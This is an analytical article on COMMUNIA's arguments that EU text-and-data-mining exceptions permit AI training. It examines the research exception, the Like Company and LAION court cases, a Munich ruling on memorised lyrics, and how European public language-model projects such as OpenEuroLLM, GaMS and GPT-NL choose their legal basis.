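# COMMUNIA's arguments for open AI training and the public-interest research exception

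## COMMUNIA's position and the EU exceptions it rests on

COMMUNIA is an international association that campaigns for the public domain, meaning works that anyone may use without permission, and for narrower copyright in Europe. Since 2023 it has argued that European Union (EU) law already lets developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train models on copyrighted works. On its reading, companies may do so unless the copyright owner objects, while universities, research institutes and libraries may do so even if the owner objects. In 2026 it asked EU lawmakers to confirm that research bodies keep this freedom when they publish a finished model for anyone, including companies, to use.

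Developers train a text or image generator on a very large collection of existing works. Software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model captures the regularities in the collection. Before training, someone has to download the works, store them and convert them to a uniform format, and each step makes copies. Copyright gives the rightsholder (the author, publisher or other owner) control over copying, so a developer needs either permission or a legal rule that makes permission unnecessary.

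### The association, its funder and its allies

According to COMMUNIA's *About* page, the association grew out of a network of more than fifty academics and activists that the European Commission originally funded. Its 2011 manifesto defines the public domain to include both works whose copyright has expired and the freedoms that open licences and copyright exceptions create. This broad definition is why COMMUNIA works on the rules for data mining.

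COMMUNIA had no significant budget for its first decade. It hired its first staff in 2022 with a grant of three million euros over eight years from Arcadia, a charitable fund of Lisbet Rausing and Peter Baldwin (COMMUNIA, 2024). Almost all its funding still comes from Arcadia, which provided €340,000 of its €346,150 in new income in 2024, with the rest coming from membership fees (COMMUNIA, 2025). That year it had a core staff of three, ten member organisations and nine individual members. Its accounts list no technology company as a donor.

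Two member organisations, Open Future and Centrum Cyfrowe, share leaders with COMMUNIA. Paul Keller and Alek Tarkowski founded Open Future, a Dutch think tank, in 2020 (Tarkowski, *About me*). Keller is its policy director and also the president of COMMUNIA, whose members re-elected him in 2025 (COMMUNIA, 2025). Tarkowski co-founded COMMUNIA as well, and has sat on the council of Centrum Cyfrowe, a Warsaw foundation whose management board he led in 2019 (Centrum Cyfrowe, *2019 annual report*, 2022). Centrum Cyfrowe's present chair, Maria Drabczyk, became a vice-president of COMMUNIA in 2025. Arcadia also helped to launch Open Future, but that grant has ended, and Open Future's budget now comes mainly from EU project money and the Open Society Foundations (Open Future, *Annual report 2025*, 2026).

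Agreement among these groups is weaker evidence because they share board members, though they publish their ties and the overlap does not make their findings wrong. COMMUNIA developed its position on AI training with Open Future, and *Targeted initiative for a better copyright environment for European creativity and innovation* (2026), which it sent to the Commission in June 2026, cites research by Centrum Cyfrowe as evidence. The same claim from all three is closer to one opinion than to three. COMMUNIA also takes part in the lawmaking it comments on. COMMUNIA (2026) lists among its 2025 activities amendments it drafted for the European Parliament's report on copyright and generative AI.

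### What the two mining exceptions allow

In the United States, a developer can plead fair use, an open-ended defence that courts weigh case by case. The EU has no equivalent, so copying without permission is lawful there only under an exception written into legislation. COMMUNIA relies on two exceptions in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Copyright in the Digital Single Market (CDSM) Directive. Both concern text and data mining, which Article 2 defines as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Mining does not always require an exception, since anyone may analyse bare facts and an older rule permits some temporary copies. But software that normalises a collection of texts before analysing it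 will often make copies that the older rule does not cover.

Article 3 contains the research exception and Article 4 the general exception. Every member state had to write both into its national law.

| | Research exception (Article 3) | General exception (Article 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as public libraries, museums and archives | Anyone, including companies |
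| Purpose | Mining for scientific research | Mining for any purpose |
| Lawful access | Required: a subscription, a licence or free availability online | Required, on similar terms |
| Opt-out for rightsholders | None | Yes; for works publicly available online, by machine-readable means |
| Keeping the copies | Allowed in secure storage for research, including later checks of results | Allowed for as long as the mining requires |
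| Contract terms against mining | Unenforceable | Can take effect as an opt-out |

*Articles 3-4*, a guide by White and Bogataj Jančič, presents the views of COMMUNIA, of which Bogataj Jančič is a vice-president, and the library association LIBER. It treats the right to keep copies, protected from contracts and technical locks, as the main difference between the two exceptions. The Directive protects three exceptions, including the research exception, from contrary contract terms, but national law has not always done so. COMMUNIA counts seventeen member states that protect all three, eight that give partial protection and two that have no explicit rule. Rightsholders may defend their servers against heavy downloading, provided the measures are proportionate and do not defeat the research exception.

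Both exceptions cover copying works and extracting data from databases, but neither creates an EU-wide right to share the copied works with others. COMMUNIA counts twenty member states whose law lets researchers share copyrighted material in some form and seven whose law does not, which matters to any team that wants to publish its training data with its model.

Rightsholders also receive no payment for research mining. In the Directive's preamble, the legislators reasoned that an exception limited to bodies doing scientific research would cause rightsholders only minimal harm, and told member states not to provide for compensation. That reasoning is sound for analysis that stays inside a university, but less obviously so for a model that any company may download and sell.

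Much therefore depends on who counts as a research organisation. The Directive's *General provisions* define one as a university, research institute or other entity whose primary goal is scientific research, or education that involves research. It must operate on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or pursue a public-interest mission recognised by a member state. A laboratory may work with private firms and use their technology, but it loses its status if a firm with decisive influence over it, for instance as a shareholder, gets its results earlier or on better terms than others. Publishing the results on equal terms to everyone would seem to avoid that problem, though it leaves open whether the training itself served scientific research. Quintais points out in *What Is a 'Research Organisation' and Why It Matters* that the same definition now has consequences for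 AI regulation as well as for copyright.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of general-purpose models to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4. COMMUNIA restated these duties in a 2024 submission to the Commission's AI Office. Providers must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content, using that office's template.

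### The argument of Policy Paper #15

COMMUNIA set out its case on 26 April 2023 in *Policy paper #15 on using copyrighted works for teaching the machine*. The paper covers only EU law and only the works used in training. It takes no position on whether a model's output can infringe copyright.

COMMUNIA first argues that training is a form of mining, so the mining exceptions apply to it. Machine learning relies heavily on correlations between features of the training data, and Article 2 lists correlations among its examples of the information that mining generates. To show that legislators intended the exceptions to cover training, COMMUNIA quotes a summary that the European Parliament published after adopting the Directive, which connects Article 4 with the development of artificial intelligence. It also cites the Commission's confirmation in reply to a parliamentary question.

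That is good evidence that legislators had machine learning in mind. It is weaker evidence that they considered systems whose text and pictures can compete with the works used to train them, since hardly anyone was selling such systems in 2019. In its report for 2024, COMMUNIA acknowledged that rightsholders still contested the point, but argued that the AI Act had largely confirmed its interpretation. The Act does support that interpretation, because a duty on model providers to respect opt-outs from mining would make little sense if training were not mining.

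The second step in COMMUNIA's argument is that requiring consent in advance would exclude works without an active owner from training, because there would be nobody to ask. Developers use works from a vast number of rightsholders, many of whom never managed their rights or have stopped doing so. Libraries had already met this difficulty when they tried to clear rights for mass digitisation, and training on the open internet involves far more owners. COMMUNIA therefore concludes that use without permission should remain the default, with an opt-out for rightsholders who want control.

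The argument is strong for forgotten web pages and out-of-print books. It is much weaker for the works of a newspaper group or a record company, because a developer can find the owner and negotiate. COMMUNIA's answer for these rightsholders is the opt-out, which they can use to keep a work out of commercial training or as an opening position in licence talks, individually or collectively. But the owner has to act first, and the opt-out has to work technically. In its 2024 submission, COMMUNIA said that only whoever controls a website, often not the author, can set signals for the whole site, and that signals attached to single files come in several competing formats. It asked for a small number of standard signals and a public registry of opt-outs. Keller has worked on standards since April 2025 as an editor of a draft vocabulary at the IETF, which develops technical standards for the internet.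 Open Future concedes that the opt-out is "only operationally meaningful" if a reliable machine-readable mechanism exists.

The research exception in Article 3 has no opt-out, so COMMUNIA holds that academic and heritage institutions may train on any work they can lawfully access, including the entire public internet. COMMUNIA argues that this contributes to academic freedom.

Finally, authors who cannot find out whether a company used their work cannot check that it respected an opt-out, and they have little basis for deciding whether to opt out. The paper therefore recommends that developers of generative models publicly disclose all the material they train on, in a "reasonable and proportionate manner" that avoids an undue burden. How detailed such a list should be has since become a separate dispute.

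COMMUNIA's position rests partly on a technical assumption, "based on our understanding of the technology", that a trained model's weights hold no copies of the training works. The paper offers no evidence for this. If the weights do retain some works in reproducible form, whoever publishes the model may be distributing copies, which an exception for copying during analysis does not obviously cover. COMMUNIA repeated the assumption in 2024 and concluded from it that a new opt-out should require a developer to remove the work from its datasets and leave it out of future models, but should not affect a model that has already finished training. Courts have since had to rule on memorisation, the retention of training works inside a model.

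COMMUNIA also raises concerns that it does not try to resolve in the paper, including creators' livelihoods and the concentration of resources in a few technology companies. It takes these concerns seriously but holds that copyright was not made to solve all of them and would often fail to address people's actual grievances. This position leaves room for other remedies.

COMMUNIA accepts some copyright limits on AI training, although people sometimes describe it as opposing them all. The first recommendation of the 2023 paper is to preserve the exceptions and the opt-out against commercial developers, and the second would make that opt-out easier to enforce. In its report for 2022 and 2023, COMMUNIA said it aimed to keep research free while "allowing creators to exercise control over the commercial use of their works". It opposes requiring everyone to get prior consent, and any opt-out that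 would bind research.

### What COMMUNIA asked for in 2026

In 2023 COMMUNIA considered existing law sufficient for the inputs to machine learning and asked legislators for no changes except on disclosure. By June 2026 it wanted further changes. Its submission to the Commission has three objectives, one of which is to increase the supply of open material through free access to publicly funded research and stronger protection for the public domain. COMMUNIA estimates that at least two million digitised public-domain books from European libraries remain under exclusive agreements with the commercial partner that scanned them.

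COMMUNIA also wants legal certainty. It asks for a broader research exception that includes sharing, protection from damages for institutions that act diligently and in good faith, and an explicit statement that training counts as mining. It also wants the law to state that research organisations and heritage institutions may publish weights and datasets under open licences without losing the research exception. Based on an interview study, it reports that developers of public models doubt whether they can rely on Article 3 if companies may later use the result. COMMUNIA's own report for 2022 and 2023 did not help them, because it described Article 3 as a right for "non-commercial researchers". The Directive defines research organisations by how they operate and who controls them, and does not mention what others later do with their results.

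The remaining objective is to fund the institutions that maintain public knowledge. Companies would pay a levy on commercial AI systems that they train on publicly available information and deploy in the EU. The levy would go into a fund for libraries, scientific repositories, projects such as Wikipedia and public-interest AI. It would be due even where the mining exceptions made the training lawful, because COMMUNIA does not present it as compensation for individual acts of copying.

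## Two court cases and the legal status of openly released models

COMMUNIA's position depends on two legal claims. The first is that training counts as text and data mining. The second is that a research body can publish a finished model for everyone and still rely on the research exception for the copying done to train it. The first claim is at issue in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, which has reached the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. The case closest to the second is a German photographer's suit against a non-profit association, which Germany's Federal Court of Justice is due to decide on 17 December 2026.

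### Like Company v Google

Like Company runs several Hungarian web portals and earns money from advertising on them. In July 2023, one portal reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, to summarise the article. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the summary included the exact dimensions of a special pool and the objections of critics, neither of which appeared in the article. Like Company sued Google in Budapest over the use of its articles between June 2023 and May 2024. It relied on a separate right in the CDSM Directive, rather than copyright, that gives press publishers control over how internet services use their publications online.

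The Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice in April 2025, according to Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case*. Two concern the chatbot's answers. The other two are whether training on press articles reproduces them, given that a model learns by matching patterns, and, if so, whether the general exception permits it. *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?*, a commentary on Wolters Kluwer's legal blog, calls the question about the exception "the billion-euro question" for AI training in the EU, but its connection to the facts "spurious at best".

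Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent member of the Court who proposes a solution before the judges deliberate, also found no such connection. On 3 November 2026 he advised the judges to reject both training questions as hypothetical. According to the press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he saw no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He added that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is the only kind of use the publishers' right covers.

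He answers the questions anyway, for completeness. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he warns that on the hypothetical matters he sometimes offers "a provisional view only", which he may refine in later cases. He concludes that training on protected works involves reproducing them, so a developer cannot avoid copyright by arguing that a model merely learns. But he concludes from the wording, context and purpose of the general exception that it permits this reproduction as a rule.

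*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the limits of this permission. Developers may not use obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or circumvent technical barriers, and they must respect machine-readable opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt, a file in which a site's operator lists what automated crawlers may fetch, as an opt-out. He would even accept a sentence in a site's terms of use, provided that current crawlers can reliably understand it. In his view, rightsholders can check whether developers comply by using the training summaries that the AI Act requires.

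Szpunar's reasoning is close to what COMMUNIA argued in 2023, and he has no stake in the dispute. But his opinion does not bind the Court, which had not given judgment or announced a date for it by early December 2026. If the judges follow him on admissibility, they will not rule on training. He was also answering a question about the general exception, so research bodies benefit only indirectly. Both exceptions use the same definition of mining, so if training counts as mining when a company does it, it probably also counts when a university does.

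Others doubt that the definition fits. In *Generative AI and Copyright* (2025), a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, Nicola Lucchi found a mismatch between the mining exceptions and the training of generative models. On this view, legislators wrote the exceptions for analysis that extracts information from works, not for systems that learn to produce similar expression. The main question is whether a model's weights are information about the training works, as a table of word frequencies is, or a means of making more works, and they are plausibly both. The Directive's wording favours Szpunar's position, because it covers any automated analysis that generates information, and the general exception sets no limit on what the miner does with that information. Lucchi's point is stronger as an argument for revising the rule than as an interpretation of the current one.

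In *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI development*, Kangxin objects more broadly that no mining exception covers, or could cover, the whole of AI training in every instance. Part of this is compatible with Szpunar's opinion, because the qualifier "as a rule" already leaves out pirated sources and reserved works. The remaining disagreement is over whether the law would allow legislators to exempt ordinary training on lawfully accessible works, which depends on the three-step test.

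### The three-step test

International treaties and EU law subject copyright exceptions to this test. An exception must apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder's legitimate interests. *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room*, also on Wolters Kluwer's blog, argues that applying the test rigorously would constrain AI training more than most participants in the debate have acknowledged. Szpunar considered each requirement in turn and concluded that the test did not change his reading of the general exception.

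To count as a special case, an exception must be bounded. The argument that this one qualifies has to be that it permits copying only for automated analysis, with lawful access and where the rightsholder has not opted out. Critics can fairly object that it lets anyone copy most of the public internet for any purpose, but Szpunar accepts that it is a special case.

Normal exploitation means the ways rightsholders ordinarily earn money from a work. Avoiding conflict with it is the hardest requirement for AI developers to meet, because some publishers now sell training licences, which developers don't need to buy if the law lets them train for free. Szpunar concedes that such a market exists, as Schrepel (2026) notes in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, but still finds no conflict. He also observes that copyright does not protect against competition as such. That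 helps answer the complaint that models produce rival texts, but is less helpful against the complaint about lost licence fees. The opt-out addresses lost fees better, since a publisher that reserves its rights can still sell a licence.

The last requirement forbids only unreasonable prejudice, so it allows some loss. Szpunar accepts that free training would reduce licensing revenue, and expects individual licensing to involve considerable transaction costs. Where those costs are high, he thinks a tariff may work better than separate negotiations.

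These last two requirements depend on facts about markets, for which the opinion gives little evidence. Schrepel counted 34 points where it makes an assertion about the market, 18 of them without a source. He does not conclude that the assertions are wrong, and he regards several as standard. A court with better evidence on licence sales could apply the same test differently.

The research exception would not necessarily pass the test just because the general exception did. It is easier to call a special case because fewer bodies can use it. But it has no opt-out, so publishers cannot protect their licence sales by reserving their rights. The result would depend on whether the legislators' assumption of minimal harm still holds for openly released models.

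### One model under Article 3, stage by stage

Paul Keller, COMMUNIA's president, made the fullest case for open release in Open Future's *Leveraging Article 3 of the CDSM Directive to build public AI models* (2025). He divides the making of a model into stages and asks which right each one involves. The relevant rights are reproduction (making copies), extraction (taking material out of a protected database) and making available (offering works to the public, for instance online). Suppose a consortium of two universities and a national library trains a language model on public web pages and the library's digitised books, many of them still in copyright, and intends to let anyone use the model.

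| Stage | What happens | Right involved | Does Article 3 cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | The consortium downloads web pages and copies the library's scans | Reproduction and extraction | Yes, with lawful access; opt-outs have no effect |
| Preparing it | It removes duplicates and converts the texts to one format | Reproduction and extraction | Yes |
| Training | It runs the texts through the model and adjusts the weights | Reproduction and extraction | Yes, if training is mining |
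| Publishing the dataset | It puts the collected texts online | Making available | No; it needs permission for texts still in copyright |
| Publishing the weights | It releases the model under an open licence | None, if the weights contain no protected works | No, but without protected works in the weights it needs no exception |
| Commercial use by a third party | A company builds the model into a paid service | None in the training texts, on the same condition | No; any new copying by the company needs its own legal basis |

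Keller argues that the research exception covers everything up to the end of training, and that releasing the model then needs no exception because the consortium is publishing what it learned from the works, not the works themselves. Research has always led to results that companies could use. A university that mines medical journals may publish the correlations it finds, and no one thinks the mining becomes unlawful when a drug company reads them.

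His conditions are that the weights must not contain the works and that the consortium must not exploit the model commercially itself. In *Article 3*, a version on Wolters Kluwer's blog, he writes that release must also fit the organisations' public-interest research missions. The condition on commercial exploitation is stricter than the Directive's definition of a research organisation, which allows profits that are reinvested, but it may be prudent because national laws vary.

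Keller also cites a legal opinion that Malte Stieper, a law professor, wrote for the German Library Association. Stieper concludes that libraries may assemble collections of texts from their holdings and mine them, for example to train a language model that analyses the holdings. He adds that a library may work with a research institution on a specific project, but he limits the right to non-commercial research. The opinion is good support for the first three rows of the table but weaker support for the last two, because a tool for analysing a library's own collection is very different from a general model that anyone can download.

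Keller's argument is therefore weakest on whether a project whose stated aim is a widely usable model still copies for scientific research, not on the absence of a rule about publishing weights. The LAION litigation is the most helpful source on this question.

### The LAION case

According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, LAION, a German non-profit that does AI research, built a free dataset of more than 5.85 billion pairs of images and descriptions for training image generators. It downloaded images from the public internet, used software to match them with their descriptions, and published the descriptions with links to the images. LAION took one image, a photograph by Robert Kneschke, from the website of a stock photo agency whose terms prohibited automated downloading.

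Kneschke sued over that copy. The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim on 27 September 2024, and the Hamburg Higher Regional Court rejected his appeal on 10 December 2025 (DLA Piper, *Robert Kneschke v. LAION*, 2025). According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*, the appeal court applied the German version of the research exception. It reasoned that building and publishing the dataset was a systematic and verifiable way to generate knowledge, and that training AI on it was applied research too.

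The Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht held that it made no difference to Kneschke's case that companies were free to use the dataset, because open access by its nature includes companies. Its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht*, gives a further reason: no private company had a decisive influence over LAION. Decisive influence is the Directive's test for when a research body loses its status, and it does not depend on what outsiders later do with the results. The court treated this test as the relevant safeguard against commercial capture.

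LAION also won under the general exception. The agency's opt-out was written in ordinary prose and did not mention mining, and the court found that software in 2021 could not have interpreted it. Szpunar's standard, which depends on what current crawlers can reliably interpret, would probably give the same result for 2021, but might well give the opposite result for the same passage now that language models can read terms of use.

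The Hamburg ruling is not final. Deutschlandfunk's *Fotograf klagt am Bundesgerichtshof gegen KI-Training* (2026) reported that the Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of the decision. If the court upholds the reasoning on research, COMMUNIA will have a strong precedent in Germany for the view that commercial reuse by others does not cancel the exception. That precedent will still concern a dataset of links, which contains no photographs, whereas a model may have retained some of its training material.

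### Memorisation

Keller's condition that the weights contain no works depends on the technical assumption COMMUNIA made in 2023. On 11 November 2025, the day Open Future published his analysis, a Munich court issued a judgment that undermines that assumption.

GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, sued OpenAI over song lyrics by nine German authors. It claimed that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and reproduced them without permission (Aera, *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, 2026). The court agreed and treated the lyrics retained in the models as copies. In its judgment (LG München I, 2025), the court accepted that the general exception covers the copies a developer makes while assembling training material. It refused to extend the exception to copying during model training, because that copying does more than prepare for mining. It also held the operator, not the user,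 responsible when simple prompts are enough to produce the lyrics.

The judgment concerns a company and the general exception, but its reasoning would also affect the hypothetical consortium, because the research exception likewise permits copying only for mining. The consortium could still collect and prepare its texts. If the model then memorised some of them, the exception would not cover training to that extent. Publishing the weights could also amount to making the memorised texts available to the public, which Article 3 does not cover.

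Open release makes this problem harder to contain. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can filter the answers and replace the model after a complaint. Once the consortium has published its model's weights, it cannot recall downloaded copies or stop others from removing a filter.

COMMUNIA's side can answer that the Munich ruling came from a court of first instance and has been appealed. A month after that ruling, Hamburg's higher court declined to read the mining provisions as excluding AI training, and Szpunar's provisional view supports the same reading. But the Hamburg case, which involved LAION, was about a dataset, and a rule that training is generally lawful does not settle the status of a model that can reproduce a particular song. The Munich court has also kept to its position. On 31 July 2026, LG München I (2026) ordered a defendant to stop copying five songs and the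 chorus of a sixth to train a music-generating model without the claimant's consent, and it applied the order to copying in the United States.

Models are more likely to memorise a text that occurs many times in the training data, so developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates. Before release, they can also test whether the model completes well-known texts from a short prompt. These tests reduce the risk but do not remove it, because they find only what the testers look for. The claim that weights hold no copies therefore needs to be checked for each model. COMMUNIA first made this claim about the technology in general, and the Munich judgment makes that version hard to defend.

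### Research training as a way round the opt-out

Another objection would remain even if a model had memorised nothing. A company that has to respect opt-outs could wait for a university to train a model on the reserved works under the research exception, then use the finished model. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, worries that commercial providers could escape opt-outs this way. Its members have no obvious reason to favour rightsholders, since no stakeholder funds or instructs the society, according to its comment on Like Company on Wolters Kluwer's blog. In the abstract of the *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, the society also warns of the opposite danger, that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which non-European multinationals sell AI as a service, without solving the problems of creators'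 consent and pay.

The Directive blocks the crudest version of the scheme, because a laboratory cannot use Article 3 if it gives a company that controls it privileged access to its results. Read literally, however, this rule applies only to companies with decisive influence over the laboratory. A firm that funds part of a project without such influence could therefore get early access while the laboratory keeps its status as a research organisation. A consortium could avoid this objection by refusing such terms and releasing the model to everyone at the same time.

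Equal access does not help a novelist who opted out and then finds a commercial service running on a model trained on her books. Keller replies that she should be compensated through the proposed levy, not through limits on research. That addresses her income but does not restore her control over the commercial use of her work, which COMMUNIA has said the opt-out should give her.

The AI Act's duty to respect opt-outs also applies to openly released models, and one could read it as a condition of putting any general-purpose model on the EU market, whichever exception the developer used for its copying. On that reading, the consortium would have to leave out works whose rightsholders had opted out, even if the research exception allowed it to copy them. The exception would then be worth little to anyone who wanted to publish a general-purpose model.

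The narrower reading fits the two laws better. Opt-outs have no effect on mining under Article 3, so a research body that relies only on that exception does not have to respect them. The Act's preamble supports this reading by describing the opt-out as a way to prevent mining unless it is done for scientific research. On this reading, the consortium still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content, and the policy would explain why it used works whose rightsholders had opted out. A company that later trains the model on new material makes its own copies. It would need the general exception or a licence for them, and the opt-outs would apply to it in full.

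## European public language models and the exceptions they rely on

Several European teams are already building the kind of model that Keller has in mind, and they disagree about which mining exception covers their training. Drabczyk and Tarkowski (2026) give the fullest account of their choices in *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union*. They conducted eight interviews with technical leads, principal investigators, and legal or data experts who worked on six language-model projects and an unnamed repository of climate publications. COMMUNIA commissioned the study from Centrum Cyfrowe and Open Future, according to its announcement, *New study*.

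The researchers used purposive sampling, deliberately picking people who build open systems. That is a reasonable way to find out which problems developers run into, but eight interviews chosen this way cannot show how common each problem is. The sponsor had a position before the research began. Both authors have close ties to the sponsor, and they write that they want to give policymakers "the necessary data and arguments to defend the scope of Article 3".

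### Which exception each project uses

| Project | Training data | Legal basis | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM (European consortium) | Existing web crawls and machine translations of them | Article 3, but it honours opt-outs | Weights, data and code under an open licence |
| GaMS (Slovenia) | Web crawls, public-domain texts, material from publishers | Article 3 for works in copyright | Open |
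| PLLuM (Poland) | Web crawls, open data, some licensed texts | Article 4 | Open |
| SOOFI (Germany) | Cleaned web-crawl datasets, open data, some licensed texts | Article 4, after starting with Article 3 | Open licence planned |
| Climate repository | Its own crawl of publications on climate and the environment | Article 3, but it honours opt-outs | Abstracts or full texts, depending on legal risk |
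| Pleias (France) | Openly licensed and public-domain texts only | No exception needed | Weights and data, openly |
| GPT-NL (Netherlands) | Public-domain, openly licensed and specially licensed texts | No exception needed | Model free for research, paid for commercial use |

OpenEuroLLM comes closest to the consortium that releases its model to everyone. It has twenty partners and a budget of €37.4 million, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM*, but no money for licences or for crawling the web itself. Its EU funding programme, Digital Europe, requires a model that businesses can use. OpenEuroLLM released its first model, Prelude 9B, on 3 December 2026. Its *Prelude 9B* describes an experimental model trained on about ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in 36 languages, with roughly 80% of the tokens in English. The consortium is also publishing the training data,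 although KIberblick's *Prelude 9B* (2026) reports that the data from the last training phase is still being prepared.

The Slovenian GaMS team continued training Gemma, a family of open models from Google, on Slovene and related languages. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (Vreš, Arčon and colleagues, 2026) explains that only about 40 billion tokens of authentic Slovene text are available, roughly a thousandth of what Meta used for its Llama 4 model. Because Google carried out the original training, Article 3 can cover only the copying that the GaMS team did.

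Four companies have also adapted GaMS, for uses that include medical records, museum displays and industrial speech recognition. The University of Ljubljana (2026) calls this transfer to industry an important part of the project. GaMS is therefore a demanding test of Keller's argument, because commercial use was part of the plan.

PLLuM's partners are all public research institutions, so they could have claimed the research exception. They chose Article 4 instead because they wanted businesses to use the model. They were more cautious than the law required, judging by Keller's analysis and the Hamburg appeal court's reasoning in the LAION case. SOOFI's caution is easier to defend because an industry association leads the project, which focuses mainly on industrial use.

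These descriptions conflict with one of the study's main findings. Drabczyk and Tarkowski write that all but one of the projects using the mining exceptions chose Article 4, yet they describe three of the five as relying on Article 3. They may have counted every project that honours opt-outs as following Article 4, which would leave only GaMS under Article 3. But a research body that voluntarily honours opt-outs keeps its other rights under Article 3, including the right to store copies for later checks. Drabczyk and Tarkowski also quote an unnamed interviewee whose project follows Article 4 because Digital Europe requires commercially usable results. The only project they describe as having Digital Europe funding is OpenEuroLLM, which they say relies on Article 3.

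The study is therefore better evidence that developers are unsure than that they avoid the research exception. COMMUNIA told the Commission that developers of public models "feel compelled to rely on" Article 4. This is accurate for PLLuM and SOOFI but not for the group as a whole.

Other evidence on legal uncertainty is mixed. ILP Lab's *Strengthening research TDM for the AI-era*, a separate interview study that included publishers, also found confusion about Article 3, but mainly about what counts as lawful access. ALLEA (2026), the federation of European academies, says the exception "ensures legal certainty" for research organisations, but it was defending Article 3 and so had a reason to emphasise how well the rule works.

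GPT-NL is a poor example for COMMUNIA's side. Keller, writing for Open Future, cites it as a case of a research organisation building public AI. But the team at TNO, the research organisation leading the project, avoids using the exceptions and plans to charge companies for the model. TNO wants the income for further development, and it assumes that Dutch competition law would prohibit it from giving away a publicly funded model. GPT-NL shows that a public developer can choose to work without Article 3, although the model was still in development in June 2026, according to CENL's *KB Becomes Launching Partner of GPT-NL* (2026).

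### The burden of opt-outs

Developers who rely on Article 4 have to find out which works have been reserved, but there is no standard way to declare a reservation. Many rightsholders use robots.txt, which was not designed for this purpose. Others state the reservation in a website's terms of use, and a notice in a single document can contradict the site's robots.txt file. Some teams check reservations by hand, even though the Directive refers to machine-readable means. One interviewee said that filtering out works based on textual opt-outs would use a significant part of the entire project's computing budget.

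Advocate General Szpunar's opinion could make that burden harder to avoid. If the Court of Justice agrees with him that opt-outs can be written in ordinary prose, developers will need software that reads the terms of every site in their data. They could read each site's terms once and apply the result to all its pages, but a small team would still have to decide what ambiguous terms mean.

More computing power would not solve the problems with opt-outs and missing source records. A crawl from before 2019 contains pages whose owners had no opt-out available at the time. When a text appears on several sites, the author's reservation of rights may be missing from the copy the crawler found. Some teams discarded whole collections because the records did not show where the texts came from.

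The burden varies with how strictly a team interprets its duties. OpenEuroLLM found compliance easier because Common Crawl, the public web archive behind much of its data, follows robots.txt. For some older material, the consortium later removed sites whose robots.txt files disallowed crawlers. Drabczyk and Tarkowski give no figures for what any project spent on this work, so their account of the burden is plausible but rests on impressions from interviews.

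A public registry of opt-outs would help and would not require changing the exceptions. Keller and Posth (2026), in *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem*, cite a feasibility study for the Commission that found an EU registry workable. Their own pilot holds more than 6.6 million verified declarations, but these cover public-domain and openly licensed works, which are easier to record because nobody is refusing permission. EARE (2026), an alliance for research and innovation, would also prefer the EU to improve how the present rules work rather than propose new legislation.

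### HPLT and the sharing of cleaned data

Crawled pages contain menus, advertising and many duplicates, which developers remove before training. HPLT, a European research project, spent six million euros on this work and produced 50 terabytes of clean text in about 200 languages. Drabczyk and Tarkowski present it as an example of waste because, they write, it is uncertain whether HPLT may share the result, so researchers each have to work with crawl data on their own.

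That overstates the problem, because anyone can download the data. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a public release of about 50 terabytes, or 30 trillion tokens. OpenEuroLLM already trains on HPLT data. It has also placed a catalogue of datasets on several European supercomputers, where researchers can read them without making further copies (OpenEuroLLM, 2026).

HPLT largely passes the legal risk on to users. In the licence for its data, HPLT (2023) waives its rights in the packaging but states that it owns none of the text. It promises to remove material from the next release after a legitimate complaint, and makes users responsible for complying with copyright law. A university with good legal advice might reasonably decline data on those terms. One interviewee had hoped to justify sharing under the part of Article 3 that lets researchers keep copies to verify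 results, but lawyers considered that argument too weak.

### The argument for public AI

Keller defines public AI as systems that organisations build in the public interest, to create public value instead of extracting as much as possible from shared information. Supporters argue that Europe needs such systems partly because commercial developers find little text and few customers in small languages. Vreš and colleagues add that users of commercial models have to send their data to large companies, whereas a hospital or ministry can run an open model on its own computers. Outside researchers can also examine an open model's training data for errors and bias, if the developer can publish it.

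GaMS gives this argument some support. Its 12-billion-parameter version did better in Slovene than the Google model it started from, and about as well as GPT-4o, a much larger but now old OpenAI model, in a public comparison of answers. The result is good evidence for adapting existing models to small languages, but weaker evidence that Europe can build competitive models from scratch, because the Slovenian team depended on Google's earlier work.

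A public developer could avoid the copyright dispute by training only on open data. Pleias does this partly because it expects the law to change and wants a dataset that is legal in every country. It also has less to check and can publish its data. However, a collection limited to open data is smaller and less varied. GPT-NL even left out Wikipedia, whose licence requires people to share adaptations on the same terms, because its team could not tell whether a model counts as an adaptation. Drabczyk and Tarkowski call this a significant downgrade.

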